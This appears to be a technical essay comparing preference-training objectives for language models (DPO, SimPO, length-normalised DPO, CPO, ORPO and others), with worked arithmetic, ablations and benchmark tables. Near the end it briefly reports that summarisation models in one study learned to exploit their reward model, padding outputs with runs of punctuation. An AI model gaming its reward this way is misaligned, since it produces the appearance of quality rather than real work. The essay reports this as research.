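The most likely outcome can be far from a typical one. If a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, which is about ten million times as likely as any particular sequence with 60 heads. But there are more than 10^28 sequences with 60 heads, so the number of heads is usually near 60 and almost never 100.

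The entropy of a language model's distribution over answers measures how widely the model spreads its probability, and is defined as the expected value of −log π_θ(y|x) when y is sampled from the model. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024) apply a standard result about entropy to preference-tuned models in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*. As the number of sampled answers grows, their mean log-likelihood converges to the negative of this entropy. The probability that the mean differs from that value by more than a fixed amount falls at least as fast as one over the number of samples.

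A high average log-likelihood on a model's own text means that the model concentrates its probability on few answers, possibly bad ones. A model that always gave the same reply would score zero, the highest possible value, whatever the reply was.

Across large batches of the trained model's own answers to a prompt, the mean log-likelihood under that model hardly varies. Batches with a higher mean DPO reward must therefore have a lower mean log-likelihood under the reference model. Tan and colleagues derive this trade-off in general and observe it in open models trained with RLHF. SimPO's argument treats the trained model's likelihood as the quantity that matters, but it is almost constant across such batches and so can't be used to distinguish good batches from bad ones.

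### The likeliest text is often poor

A decoder that did maximise likelihood might not be desirable. The clearest early evidence is from machine translation. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) wrote an exact search to find a model's most likely German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences. For 51.8% of the sentences, that translation was empty, containing only the end marker. Exact search scored 2.1 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, while beam search with ten beams scored 30.3. Beam search was usable because it failed to find the most likely translation for 57.7% of the sentences.

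Their follow-up comes close to testing the average directly. They used exact search to find the translation with the highest length-normalised score for 48.3% of the sentences, a subset that kept the running time manageable. These translations had a BLEU score of 36.4, compared with 27.2 for those with the highest sum and 37.0 for those from ordinary beam search without normalisation. Maximising the average therefore worked much better than maximising the sum, but still no better than beam search, a cruder method that maximises neither.

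For open-ended writing, the average itself can be too high. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, had GPT-2 Large continue web documents under different decoders, with 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens for each. They report perplexity, which is the exponential of minus the average log-likelihood, so their figures convert directly:

| Text | Perplexity | Average log-likelihood | Passages ending in a loop |
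|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | −2.52 | 0.28% |
| Beam search, 16 beams | 1.48 | −0.39 | 28.94% |
| Greedy | 1.50 | −0.41 | 73.66% |
| Sampling, temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | −2.33 | 0.66% |
| Top-p sampling, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | −2.57 | 0.36% |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 22.73 | −3.12 | 0.22% |

Holtzman and colleagues found that greedy decoding and beam search produced text far more likely, per token, than human writing. Plain sampling produced text that was less likely than human writing and often incoherent. Top-p sampling came closest to the per-token likelihood of human writing and scored best on a measure combining human judgement and diversity. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that people avoid stating the obvious, so they would not write a text in which every word is predictable.

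Instruction tuning, which GPT-2 lacked, reduces how often a model's most likely output is empty. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, used exact search to find the most likely outputs of three 7-billion-parameter models for 1,000 instructions. The most likely output was empty for 70.7% of prompts with the original LLaMA, but for only 16% with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco, two versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. The empty outputs mostly came from open-ended questions. The tuned models also had other failures. Guanaco's most likely output was often a piece of the prompt, and for 46 prompts Alpaca's was a placeholder meaning that there was no output.

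Yoshida and colleagues argue that the likeliest text can be an error even under a perfectly trained model. If a scientific paper had 2^100 equally good abstracts, and one training example in a trillion were instead one of ten stock errors, each error would be far likelier than any single good abstract. A sampler would produce an error once in a trillion tries, while a search for the likeliest text would return one every time. Length normalisation removes the advantage of very short errors, but it doesn't help against an error, such as a copy of the input, that is as long as a good answer.

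In 2026, Zenn and Geiping ran a broader test of eight decoding methods on recent pretrained and post-trained models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, using six benchmarks with checkable answers. Changing a decoder's settings nearly always changed how probable its answers were, but higher probability went with lower accuracy about as often as with higher accuracy. Across different prompts, post-trained models tended to give higher probability to their correct answers. Zenn and Geiping found no consistent relationship between probability and correctness among answers to the same prompt, which is the kind of comparison used in a preference pair. Their benchmarks mostly test mathematics, code and factual knowledge, so the result may not carry over fully to the chat answers that SimPO targets.

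Some evidence points the other way. Karan and Du sampled whole answers from pretrained models in proportion to their probability raised to a power, which favoured likelier answers. This nearly matched reinforcement learning on a mathematics benchmark and beat the mathematics-trained comparison model on AlpacaEval 2. The gains seem real but uneven. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, reproduced most of the benefit of one such sampler by periodically keeping the likeliest partial answers. When they fine-tuned models to match the sharpened distribution more faithfully, the fine-tuned models beat low-temperature sampling only where the original model already suited the task.

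*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports less favorable results from applying Karan and Du's method to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The share of responses ending in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. Accuracy rose on the 30 problems from 2025 and didn't change on the 90 from earlier years. Favoring likelier answers can also lower accuracy when a system takes a vote among several samples. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) found that sharpening did so in seven of nine such settings, by as much as 18.5 percentage points, because it can strengthen one likely wrong answer over many moderately likely correct ones.

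All four papers sharpen the summed likelihood, so they are relevant to the general idea that likelier text is better, but only indirectly to average log-likelihood.

### The premise as an approximation

Taken literally, the premise is therefore false for every decoder in the SimPO benchmarks. But Meng and colleagues wrote "approximately", and there is a reasonable case for that weaker claim.

A decoder makes the same kind of decision at every token and keeps no running total of log-likelihood. The geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, 0.37 for A and 0.30 for B, measures how well the answer fits those decisions at a typical step, and it doesn't fall merely because an answer is long. Sharper decoding also tends to raise the average log-likelihood. For GPT-2, the average is −3.12 at temperature 1, −2.33 at temperature 0.9 and −0.41 for greedy decoding. In that loose sense decoders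 push text towards a higher average, but they don't select answers by it, and one unlikely token early on can lead to a completely different answer.

The summed log-likelihood gives the exact probability of one string, but users care about *kinds* of answer. A longer answer usually has more paraphrases. Suppose A has e^190 variants about as likely as itself, and B has e^100. The total probability is then e^−10 for A's kind and e^−20 for B's, so the model gives answers like A about 22,000 times as often as answers like B, even though B as a string is 80 nats more likely than A. In this example, the average log-likelihood correctly favors A, while the sum favors B. I think this is the best argument for the premise that average log-likelihood governs generation, but it depends on the number of variants.

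If there are instead e^170 variants of A, their total probability is e^−30, and answers like B become more common. Neither measure accounts for the number of paraphrases, so neither is enough to determine which kind of answer a model will give.

The SimPO paper gives an example in which average log-likelihood is a misleading guide to the length of generated answers. On held-out answers, the correlation between average log-likelihood and length was 0.59 for the DPO model and 0.34 for the SimPO model. If the average governed generation, the DPO model should write longer answers, but Meng and colleagues note that its answers were about as long as SimPO's or slightly shorter.

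Decoding therefore gives no general reason to prefer the average log-likelihood to the sum, or to a beam-search score with a length-penalty exponent of 0.6. Any justification for dividing by length has to come from its effect on training.

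## SimPO and other objectives that reward likelihood directly

SimPO, the objective proposed by Meng and colleagues, is DPO's loss with the reference model removed and a division by length and a target margin added. They defend the division mainly by what happens in training without it. Several groups had already trained models on their own likelihood, with or without the division, which gives a fair amount of earlier experience to compare with theirs.

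### From DPO's loss to SimPO's

Without the reference model, DPO's loss on a pair becomes

−log σ(β log π_θ(y_w|x) − β log π_θ(y_l|x)),

which rewards the summed log-likelihood. Take the worked pair from the section on the two rankings. DPO training left the preferred answer, with 120 tokens, at a sum of −144 and an average of −1.20. It left the dispreferred answer, with 80 tokens, at −84 and −1.05. If y_l stays where it is, the average of y_w has to rise to −0.70 before the two sums are equal. The model must find the tokens of the longer answer far more predictable than those of the shorter one just to draw level. This is the inflation that Meng and colleagues expect to damage the output.

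When y_w is the shorter answer, its summed log-likelihood tends to be higher than y_l's from the start, so the loss is already low and the model learns little from the pair. Meng and colleagues trained a model on the summed log-likelihood and found that, on such pairs, the model's average log-likelihood was still higher for y_l.

Dividing each sum by its number of tokens gives SimPO's reward, (β/|y|) log π_θ(y|x). The target margin γ then enters as a constant that the reward of y_w has to overcome:

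−log σ((β/|y_w|) log π_θ(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π_θ(y_l|x) − γ).

The argument for γ comes from classification, where a wider margin between classes often helps a model generalise. Meng and colleagues also compare γ to the constant for home advantage in Bradley-Terry models of sport. The analogy is loose because the home team is known before the match, whereas SimPO handicaps whichever answer the judge preferred, which is known only after the judgement. With γ = 1 and equal rewards, the formula gives each answer a 27% chance of beating the other, so the two chances don't add up to one. γ is therefore better understood as a training target than as part of a model of how people choose.

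Since β scales the reward, a margin of γ corresponds to a lead of γ/β in average log-likelihood. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the lead as γ itself, which is right only for β = 1. The target lead varies a lot between the experiments. For Mistral-Base, Meng and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B themselves and then trained it on UltraFeedback with β = 2.0 and γ = 1.6. At the resulting target lead of 0.8 nats per token, the typical token of y_w is about 2.2 times as probable as that of y_l. Mistral-Instruct starts from the ready-made chat model. That model answers each UltraFeedback prompt five times, and a small reward model picks the best and worst answers as the pair. There β = 2.5 and γ = 0.3, so the target lead is only 0.12 nats per token.

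### The gradient on the worked pair

The gradient of SimPO's loss on one pair is

−β · s · ((1/|y_w|) ∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − (1/|y_l|) ∇log π_θ(y_l|x)),

where the weight s is σ(r(x, y_l) − r(x, y_w) + γ) and r is SimPO's reward. DPO's gradient has the same form without the two divisions by length, and its weight uses the log-ratio reward and no γ.

With β = 2 and γ = 1, the worked pair has SimPO rewards of −2.4 for y_w and −2.1 for y_l. The reward margin is −0.3, 1.3 below the target. The table compares the two losses on the same likelihoods, before and after the DPO training in the example.

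| | DPO, β = 0.1 | SimPO, β = 2, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss before | 0.69 | 1.87 |
| Loss after | 0.15 | 1.54 |
| Weight before | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Weight after | 0.14 | 0.79 |

On a pair whose likelihoods are still in the wrong order, DPO's weight has fallen by 72% from its initial value and SimPO's by 7%. SimPO's weight would fall to DPO's 0.14 only once y_w led by 1.4 nats per token. Its weight is exactly 0.5 when the lead reaches γ/β and declines gradually beyond that, although *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) describes the push as ending there. The same paper objects that a margin of this kind keeps driving the model towards extreme probabilities whether or not the preferred answer is true. That is a fair description, since the loss contains only labels and likelihoods, but DPO's loss doesn't check facts either.

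The weights exaggerate the difference between DPO and SimPO in one respect. The size of the gradient on a single token's log-probability is the weight multiplied by β and, for SimPO, divided by the answer's length. After training, this is 0.014 for DPO. For SimPO it is 0.013 on the tokens of y_w and 0.020 on those of y_l, which is not much larger in absolute terms. But Meng and colleagues train with Adam, an optimiser that largely cancels any constant factor in the gradient. The relative weight a loss gives to different pairs therefore matters more, and DPO's weight on this pair has mostly faded while SimPO's has not.

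The target margin γ raises SimPO's weights on both correctly and incorrectly ranked pairs and brings those weights closer together. Without the margin, the weight on the worked pair would be 0.57, and the weight on a pair with the same averages in the right order would be 0.43. With γ = 1, the weights are 0.79 and 0.67. Training therefore continues to put substantial weight on pairs the model already ranks correctly, rather than concentrating on the ones it gets wrong.

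Dividing by length also changes how the update is split between the two answers in a pair. Under DPO every token counts equally, so long answers get more of the total update, and Meng and colleagues cite earlier work in which long answers dominated training. SimPO gives each answer the same total weight, however long it is. In the pair where a paragraph of advice competes with "You're welcome.", the few tokens of the short reply would together be pushed down as hard as the whole paragraph is pushed up.

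### RRHF, SLiC-HF, CPO and ORPO

*RRHF* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used average log-likelihood as a reward about a year before SimPO. It was meant as a simpler substitute for PPO, which usually keeps four models in memory. A reward model scores several answers to each prompt, typically four that the model wrote before training and two from the dataset. For every two answers that the trained model's average log-likelihood ranks in the opposite order to the reward model's scores, the loss adds the difference between the averages, which is 0.15 on the worked pair. Once the order is right, this term is zero. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues left out a margin because they got good results without one and tuning it took time. They also add an ordinary supervised loss on the highest-scoring answer. They note that the finished model can serve as a reward model, since it was trained to rank answers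 by average log-likelihood.

*SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) used the sum of token log-probabilities instead of the average, with a margin δ of 1, to train models that summarise Reddit posts. Its supervised term raises the likelihood of a target summary, which keeps the model close to its starting point without keeping a second copy in memory. One variant was trained directly on people's comparisons of other models' summaries. Its loss fell as expected, but its summaries kept getting longer. A second variant, trained on ranked samples from the model itself, converged reliably.

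Both variants sum, so the first result doesn't prove that summing causes runaway length. Zhao and colleagues suspect the off-policy text is the cause. The variant that converged still wrote longer summaries, at about 38 words, compared with 24 for the fine-tuned model it started from and 27 for the human-written ones.

*Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Xu, Sharaf and colleagues, 2024) introduced CPO for machine translation, to avoid the memory and time that DPO needs for its reference model. CPO replaces the reference with a uniform one, so that the reference terms for the preferred and rejected translations cancel, and adds a supervised term on the preferred translation. The cancellation requires a reference that gives every *complete* answer the same probability. If the reference instead chose each token uniformly from a vocabulary of 32,000, an answer's log-probability would fall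 by about 10.4 nats with each extra token, and the terms would cancel only for answers of equal length.

Xu and colleagues also prove that the reference-free loss is an upper bound, up to a constant, on a DPO loss. That DPO loss uses an ideal model of the preferred translations as its reference, whereas DPO normally uses the fine-tuned model that training starts from. The theorem therefore doesn't show that CPO approximates DPO in practice.

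Two translations of one sentence usually have similar lengths, so the sum's bias is probably less harmful in translation than in chat. CPO is still used for translation, and *Cross-Preference Learning for Sentence-Level and Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) builds on its loss. In chat, Meng and colleagues write that CPO's answers were on average 50% longer than SimPO's. Their detailed figures support this only for Mistral-Instruct. In the other three settings, CPO's answers on AlpacaEval 2 ranged from 2% shorter to 39% longer than SimPO's.

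Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) merges supervised fine-tuning and preference training into one stage. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, first fine-tuned a small model on the preferred answers from Anthropic's dialogue data and found that the dispreferred answers also became more likely, sometimes more likely than the preferred ones. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that supervised fine-tuning barely improves likelihood rankings, and it led Hong and colleagues to add a mild penalty on the dispreferred answer, y_l, during fine-tuning.

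ORPO's penalty compares the odds p/(1 − p) of the two answers, where p is the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities. In the worked pair, p is 0.30 for y_w and 0.35 for y_l, so the odds are 0.43 and 0.54, and the preference loss is 0.81. Hong and colleagues interpret odds of k as meaning that the model is k times as likely to write the answer as not to. That would be correct if p were the probability of the whole answer, but p is an average over tokens, and the model's actual probability of writing y_w is about 3 × 10^−63.

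ORPO's penalty is nonetheless closely related to SimPO's. *RainbowPO* (2024) proves an inequality implying that ORPO's preference loss never exceeds a SimPO loss with γ = 0 and β = 1/(1 − p), where p is the value for y_l. For the worked pair, that β is 1.54. The two objectives differ mostly in how much weight they give the preference loss. ORPO multiplies it by a constant λ, which Hong and colleagues set between 0.1 and 0.25 for their larger models. At λ = 0.1, the preference loss contributes 0.08 to the total on the worked pair, and the supervised term contributes 1.20.

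In the table below, S is the summed log-likelihood of the answer in the subscript, A is its average log-likelihood, and o is the odds.

| Objective | Preference term | Likelihood | Supervised term |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF | max(0, A_l − A_w) | averaged | on the best-scoring answer |
| SLiC-HF | max(0, δ − S_w + S_l) | summed | on a target answer, weighted by λ |
| CPO | −log σ(βS_w − βS_l) | summed | on y_w |
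| ORPO | −λ log σ(log o_w − log o_l) | averaged | on y_w |
| SimPO | −log σ(βA_w − βA_l − γ) | averaged | none |

### Training without an anchor

SimPO is the only objective in the table with no supervised term, and it also has no KL penalty, so nothing in its loss keeps the model near its starting point. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that such a model is freer to drift or collapse, and Meng and colleagues concede that a model trained with SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while its text degenerates. They did not see this in well-tuned runs, which they attribute to a small learning rate, varied training data and the general robustness of large language models.

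The SimPO paper's direct evidence that the trained model stays close to the reference model is that the KL divergence between them stayed reasonably small. But the paper measured this on preferred answers from held-out data, whereas the penalty in RLHF averages over text that the trained model writes. A model's own outputs could drift from the reference without changing this measurement much.

A low learning rate seems to act partly as an anchor. When Meng and colleagues trained the chat version of Llama 3 8B at a learning rate of 5 × 10^−7, its score on a test of school mathematics fell from 78.5% to 77.0%. At 10^−6, the score fell to 57.4%, although the length-controlled win rate was nine points higher than at the lower learning rate.

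They also tried adding a supervised term to SimPO, on the same Llama model with preference labels from a stronger reward model. The length-controlled win rate dropped from 53.7% to 41.4%. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 55.7% to 64.1%, still below the 68.7% the model scored before preference training. The supervised term evidently protects some abilities, but it greatly lowers performance on chat benchmarks.

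### Computing costs

Xu and colleagues say DPO needs twice the memory and processing time because of its second model. Meng and colleagues measured much smaller savings with SimPO. When they trained Llama 3 8B on eight H100 processors, SimPO took roughly 20% less time and used about 10% less memory per processor than a standard DPO implementation.

Common rules of thumb predict figures close to these. The reference model only evaluates each answer, while the trained model also computes gradients, which takes about twice as long as the evaluation. DPO therefore does about four units of work for every three that SimPO does. A frozen copy in 16-bit precision takes 2 bytes of memory per parameter, compared with about 16 bytes for a model in training with its gradients and optimiser data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the saving for a model with 70 billion parameters at 70 to 140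 gigabytes, which is a lot of memory but a small fraction of what such a training run needs.

A footnote in the SimPO paper qualifies the memory figure. The reference model never changes, so a developer can compute its log-likelihoods before training, store one number per answer and unload the model. DPO then needs no more memory than SimPO. Meng and colleagues note that this isn't standard practice. Computing the values in advance would not save much time in their experiments, because they pass over the data only once and the reference model has to evaluate every answer once either way.

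### Agreement by definition

Meng and colleagues write that SimPO "completely" eliminates the discrepancy between reward and average log-likelihood, and they support this with a table that cross-tabulates the two rankings on the training pairs. The claim is true because SimPO's reward is the average log-likelihood multiplied by a positive constant, which can't change the ranking. The table is therefore not evidence about training, since the rankings would agree just as perfectly for a model that had never seen a preference pair.

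They would also agree when both are wrong, as they are on the worked pair. With SimPO, however, the loss reflects the error, so training pushes the model toward the correct order but doesn't guarantee it. The SimPO models that Deng and colleagues tested still got some UltraFeedback pairs wrong.

Later papers sometimes restate the claim more broadly. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), which derives SimPO from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, describes the reward ranking as aligned with the "generation-time likelihood ranking". At temperature 1, an answer's log-likelihood is the sum of its token log-probabilities. SimPO's reward uses their average, so it can rank two answers differently when their lengths differ. SimPO therefore removes the discrepancy only with the average log-probability. Whether that improves the text is an empirical question.

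### What the ablations separate

Meng and colleagues removed length normalisation and the target margin one at a time. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4% | 17.1% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9% | 19.1% |
| SimPO with γ = 0 | 16.8% | 30.9% |

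Removing length normalisation did the most damage, and Meng and colleagues found long, repetitive passages in the resulting text. On Mistral-Base, the average answer grew from 1,868 to 2,345 characters. (The SimPO paper's table gives no unit, but the documentation of *AlpacaEval* compares outputs in characters, and so does *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) when it reports lengths on this benchmark.)

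Extra length can't fully explain why the win rate falls without length normalisation. On AlpacaEval 2, Mistral-Instruct's win rate fell by 13 points even though its answers became slightly shorter, from 2,193 to 2,067 characters. On Arena-Hard, its answers became about a quarter longer.

Without length normalisation, the rank correlation between average log-likelihood and length on held-out answers was 0.82, compared with 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. A model trained on summed log-likelihoods learns to make each token of a long answer more predictable, as the arithmetic of the worked pair suggests. DPO's correlation is in between because the reference model's summed log-likelihood also drops with length, so subtracting it removes part of the effect. SimPO's correlation is about the same as the supervised fine-tuned model's, so normalisation seems to keep preference training from strengthening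 the link between length and likelihood, rather than removing the link that was already there.

Some of the damage from removing normalisation might come from using a β that was too large for sums. The paper lists a single β for Mistral-Base, 2.0, chosen for average log-probabilities. If the run without normalisation kept it, the loss multiplied differences between summed log-probabilities by 2, whereas DPO and CPO use 0.1 or less. The worked pair would then have a reward margin of −120 instead of −0.3, and nearly every pair would get a weight close to 0 or 1. However, a smaller β may not have prevented the damage, since CPO, which uses sums with a much smaller β but adds a supervised term, scored only 9.8% on Mistral-Base.

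SimPO without length normalisation did worse than DPO in both settings, which is a problem for the mismatch argument. This version has no reference model, and its reward is the sum of the token log-probabilities, which exactly matches sampling at temperature 1. If matching the reward to generation were what improved the text, this version should have beaten DPO.

The results for γ = 0 also suggest that the new reward can explain only part of SimPO's lead over DPO. On Mistral-Base, changing the reward without adding a margin beats DPO by 1.7 points, and the margin adds another 4.7. On Mistral-Instruct, the corresponding gains are 4.1 and 1.2 points, which makes sense because the tuned margin is small there. The standard deviation of the ordinary win rates is a little over one point, so the smallest of these differences may be noise. As γ increases, the win rate rises and then falls.

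Neither ablation tests a length-normalised version of DPO, which would restore the reference model while keeping the division by length. That comparison would separate the effects of the two changes SimPO makes to DPO's reward.

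## Length normalisation with the reference model kept

Three groups described a length-normalised version of DPO in June and July 2024: Grinsztajn, Flet-Berliac and colleagues in *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, and Meng and colleagues in an appendix they added to the SimPO paper.

### The average log-ratio

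Length-normalised DPO gives an answer the implicit reward

(β/|y|) · (log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)),

which is β times the average log-ratio per token. The loss on a pair is still −log σ of the reward margin. With A for average log-likelihood under the trained model, as before, and R for the same average under the reference model, that margin is

β · [ (A_w − A_l) + (R_l − R_w) ].

This is the decomposition of DPO's margin with averages in place of sums. It still contains a reference gap, so the reward can still rank a pair differently from the average log-likelihood. In the worked pair from the section on the two rankings, the averaged reference gap is −0.90 + 1.25 = 0.35 and the trained model's own difference is −1.20 + 1.05 = −0.15, which gives a total of 0.20. At β = 5 the reward margin is 1.0 in favour of y_w, but the average log-likelihood is still higher for y_l.

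Length normalisation reduces the mismatch on this pair. Most of the summed gap of 78 came from the difference in length, and averaging removes that part. The threshold that Chen and colleagues derived also applies to the averages, so they reach the right order once the loss falls to −log σ(5 × 0.35), or 0.16. The pair's weight in the gradient is then still 0.15, whereas under ordinary DPO with β = 0.1 it had dropped to 0.0004 by the time the sums changed order.

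Length-normalised DPO and ordinary DPO need very different values of β. If both answers have n tokens, normalised DPO with a given β is the same as ordinary DPO with β/n. A β of 5 in normalised DPO therefore corresponds to a β of 0.1 in ordinary DPO for answers of 50 tokens, and 0.01 for answers of 500.

### The test in the SimPO paper

Meng and colleagues trained Mistral-Base and Mistral-Instruct with length-normalised DPO, and with a version of DPO that has SimPO's fixed margin but does not divide by length.

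| | AlpacaEval 2, Base | AlpacaEval 2, Instruct | Arena-Hard, Base | Arena-Hard, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% | 10.4% | 16.3% |
| DPO, length-normalised | 21.0% | 21.7% | 15.2% | 15.6% |
| DPO with a fixed margin | 15.2% | 23.0% | 10.3% | 14.7% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% | 16.6% | 21.0% |

On Mistral-Base, length normalisation alone recovers 5.9 of the 6.4 points that separate DPO from SimPO on AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled win rate. The normalised model still had a reference term in its reward, so the reference mismatch can't be the reason DPO scored lower there. SimPO's lead over length-normalised DPO is somewhat larger on the ordinary win rate, at 20.8% against 17.7%.

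On Mistral-Instruct, length normalisation with the reference model kept lowers the length-controlled win rate by 5.1 points, and SimPO's advantage appears only without the reference model. This result is compatible with the mismatch explanation but doesn't establish it.

Meng and colleagues attribute the contrast to the training data. The preference pairs for Mistral-Base have a strong length bias, so a model trained on them with ordinary DPO can give long answers too much probability. In the Mistral-Instruct pairs, the preferred and dispreferred answers have similar lengths, so there is little bias to correct.

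That explains the lack of benefit, but not the loss of five points. If the two answers in every pair were equally long, normalised DPO would be ordinary DPO with a smaller β on longer pairs. Any harm would then have to come from β, and a different value might have avoided it. The small change on Arena-Hard, from 16.3% to 15.6%, is another reason not to draw strong conclusions from the five-point drop.

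SimPO and normalised DPO also differ in the target margin, so a closer comparison uses SimPO with γ = 0, which scored 16.8% on Mistral-Base and 30.9% on Mistral-Instruct in the ablations. Apart from tuning, this version differs from normalised DPO only in having no reference term. Keeping the reference model raises the score by 4.2 points on Mistral-Base and lowers it by 9.2 on Mistral-Instruct. If the mismatch reliably damaged the text, removing the reference should have helped both models.

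### The reference term as a margin for each pair

Meng and colleagues suggest that DPO gains little from a fixed margin because it already has one for every pair. Their argument only rearranges the loss:

−log σ(β log π_θ(y_w|x) − β log π_θ(y_l|x) − γ_ref),

where γ_ref = β (log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x)). This is the loss of a reference-free objective on summed log-likelihoods, except that the margin varies from pair to pair. It equals −β times the reference gap.

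SimPO's γ is always positive, whereas γ_ref is negative whenever the reference model favours y_l. In the worked pair, γ_ref is −7.8, so y_w can trail y_l by 78 nats before the loss rises above its starting value. Adding a fixed margin of about 1 would have little effect on such a pair. The fixed margin changed the win rate by 0.1 points on Mistral-Base, which is consistent with this, but lowered it by 3.8 points on Mistral-Instruct.

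Ahrabian and colleagues show that the same rearrangement turns normalised DPO into SimPO with the margin β(R_w − R_l), though their formula leaves out the β. On the worked pair with β = 5, this margin is −1.75. They suggest it may have an advantage over a constant margin. Pairs that the reference model already separates well get a large margin, and pairs it scores similarly get a small one, so a wrong label on a pair with similar scores should do less damage.

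The mismatch argument treats the same property as a defect, since the loss sets the lowest target for the pairs that start furthest in the wrong order. Which view is right depends on why the reference model disagrees with the label. A negative margin limits the harm from a mistaken label, but it lets the error persist when the reference model is wrong about a good answer.

Ahrabian and colleagues give a separate reason for dividing by length, which is that the reward varies more for long answers. Subtracting the reference log-likelihood already removes much of the effect of length on the reward's average level, but not this difference in spread. Suppose each token's log-ratio varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. The sum would have a standard deviation of 1.0 over 100 tokens and 2.0 over 400, while the average would have a standard deviation of 0.010 and 0.005 respectively.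 Under this assumption, dividing by length overcorrects and makes the rewards of short answers more variable than those of long ones.

### The averaging operator

Grinsztajn and colleagues at Cohere derive the normalised loss from a modified version of the RLHF problem. They start from the inconsistency that supervised training averages its loss over tokens, whereas RLHF and DPO use the summed log-likelihood.

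They define an averaging operator F, which replaces each answer's probability by the geometric mean of its token probabilities and rescales:

Fπ(y|x) = π(y|x)^(1/|y|) / Z_F(x).

A second operator, T, takes a model to the optimum of the penalised reward problem with that model as the reference, so Tπ(y|x) is proportional to π(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). The standard RLHF solution is Tπ_ref. They propose instead

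π̃ = F⁻¹ T F π_ref.

One first averages the reference model, then finds the optimum relative to the averaged model, and then undoes the averaging to get back an ordinary language model.

As in DPO, nobody has to compute these distributions. Applying F to both sides gives Fπ̃ = TFπ_ref. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = (β/|y|) log(π̃(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x),

where Z(x) collects the rescaling constants and cancels within a pair, leaving the loss of normalised DPO. The derivation also works with other pairwise losses, including IPO's squared loss.

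Solving the same equation for the model shows what the method has changed:

π̃(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( |y| · (r(x, y)/β − log Z(x)) ).

The exponent in DPO's optimum is r/β − log Z. In normalised DPO it has an additional factor of |y|, so the reward acts on every token. If r/β exceeds the threshold log Z by 0.01 for two answers, a 100-token answer becomes 2.7 times as likely as under the reference model and a 400-token answer 55 times. If r/β falls below the threshold by the same amount, the answers become less likely by the same factors. Normalised DPO thus solves the RLHF problem for a reward measured from the threshold and multiplied by length, and its optimal model depends strongly on length.

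To test the loss, Grinsztajn and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to summarise Reddit posts. They trained a reward model on human comparisons and used it to relabel the preference pairs and score the summaries. They then compared DPO and IPO with their averaged versions over two passes through the data, choosing β for each from five values. The best β was 0.1 for DPO and 3 for averaged DPO, and 0.01 for IPO and 0.3 for averaged IPO. In both cases the best β was 30 times larger with averaging, which is roughly what we would expect from the conversion by length for summaries of 35 to 70 tokens.

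The averaged methods improved more slowly than the standard ones at first, then reached higher rewards, and finally settled at about the same level. Their summaries were shorter at first and longer by the end. All four methods eventually learned to exploit the reward model, but the averaged ones did so more visibly, ending some summaries with long runs of punctuation.

Grinsztajn and colleagues plotted reward against length, excluding the last half pass of training, and found that the averaged methods achieved higher rewards at a given length. This advantage held provided that training stopped early enough. The same reward model supplied the labels and scored the summaries, and no people judged them.

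### Comparisons under wider tuning

Ahrabian and colleagues used roughly 86,000 GPU hours to search over settings for DPO, normalised DPO and SimPO. They trained Phi-3 Medium on one dataset about safety and helpfulness, tested it on prompts from another, and used a separate reward model to judge the responses. The three methods performed similarly at their best settings. Normalised DPO's mean score was 0.3% above DPO's, and SimPO's was 2.7% above DPO's. In direct comparisons, SimPO's best model beat each of the others on about 51% of prompts. The search covered 24 combinations of SimPO's own constants, against six for normalised DPO and five for DPO, which gave SimPO more chances to produce a high-scoring run.

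The methods differed more clearly in answer length and in how much their settings mattered. Normalised DPO's answers were 16% shorter than DPO's, and SimPO's were 23% shorter. DPO's performance fell sharply between its best run and its 75th-percentile run, while the other two declined less. KL divergence from the starting model was 26% lower for normalised DPO than for DPO, and 21% lower for SimPO, but this divergence is summed over tokens, so shorter answers automatically reduce it. The per-token figures work out at about 0.46 for DPO, 0.40 for normalised DPO and 0.47 for SimPO. Per token, only normalised DPO, which combines normalisation with a reference model, stayed closer to the starting model than DPO did.

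The comparison later developers cite most often is in *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly released chat models. Its developers trained an early supervised checkpoint on UltraFeedback and averaged the results over a set of benchmarks.

| Method | Learning rate | β | Passes over the data | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | | | | 55.7 |
| DPO | 5 × 10^−7 | 0.1 | 3 | 55.2 |
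| SimPO | 5 × 10^−7 | 2 | 1 | 51.8 |
| SimPO | 5 × 10^−7 | 10 | 1 | 52.9 |
| Normalised DPO | 5 × 10^−7 | 2 | 3 | 46.8 |
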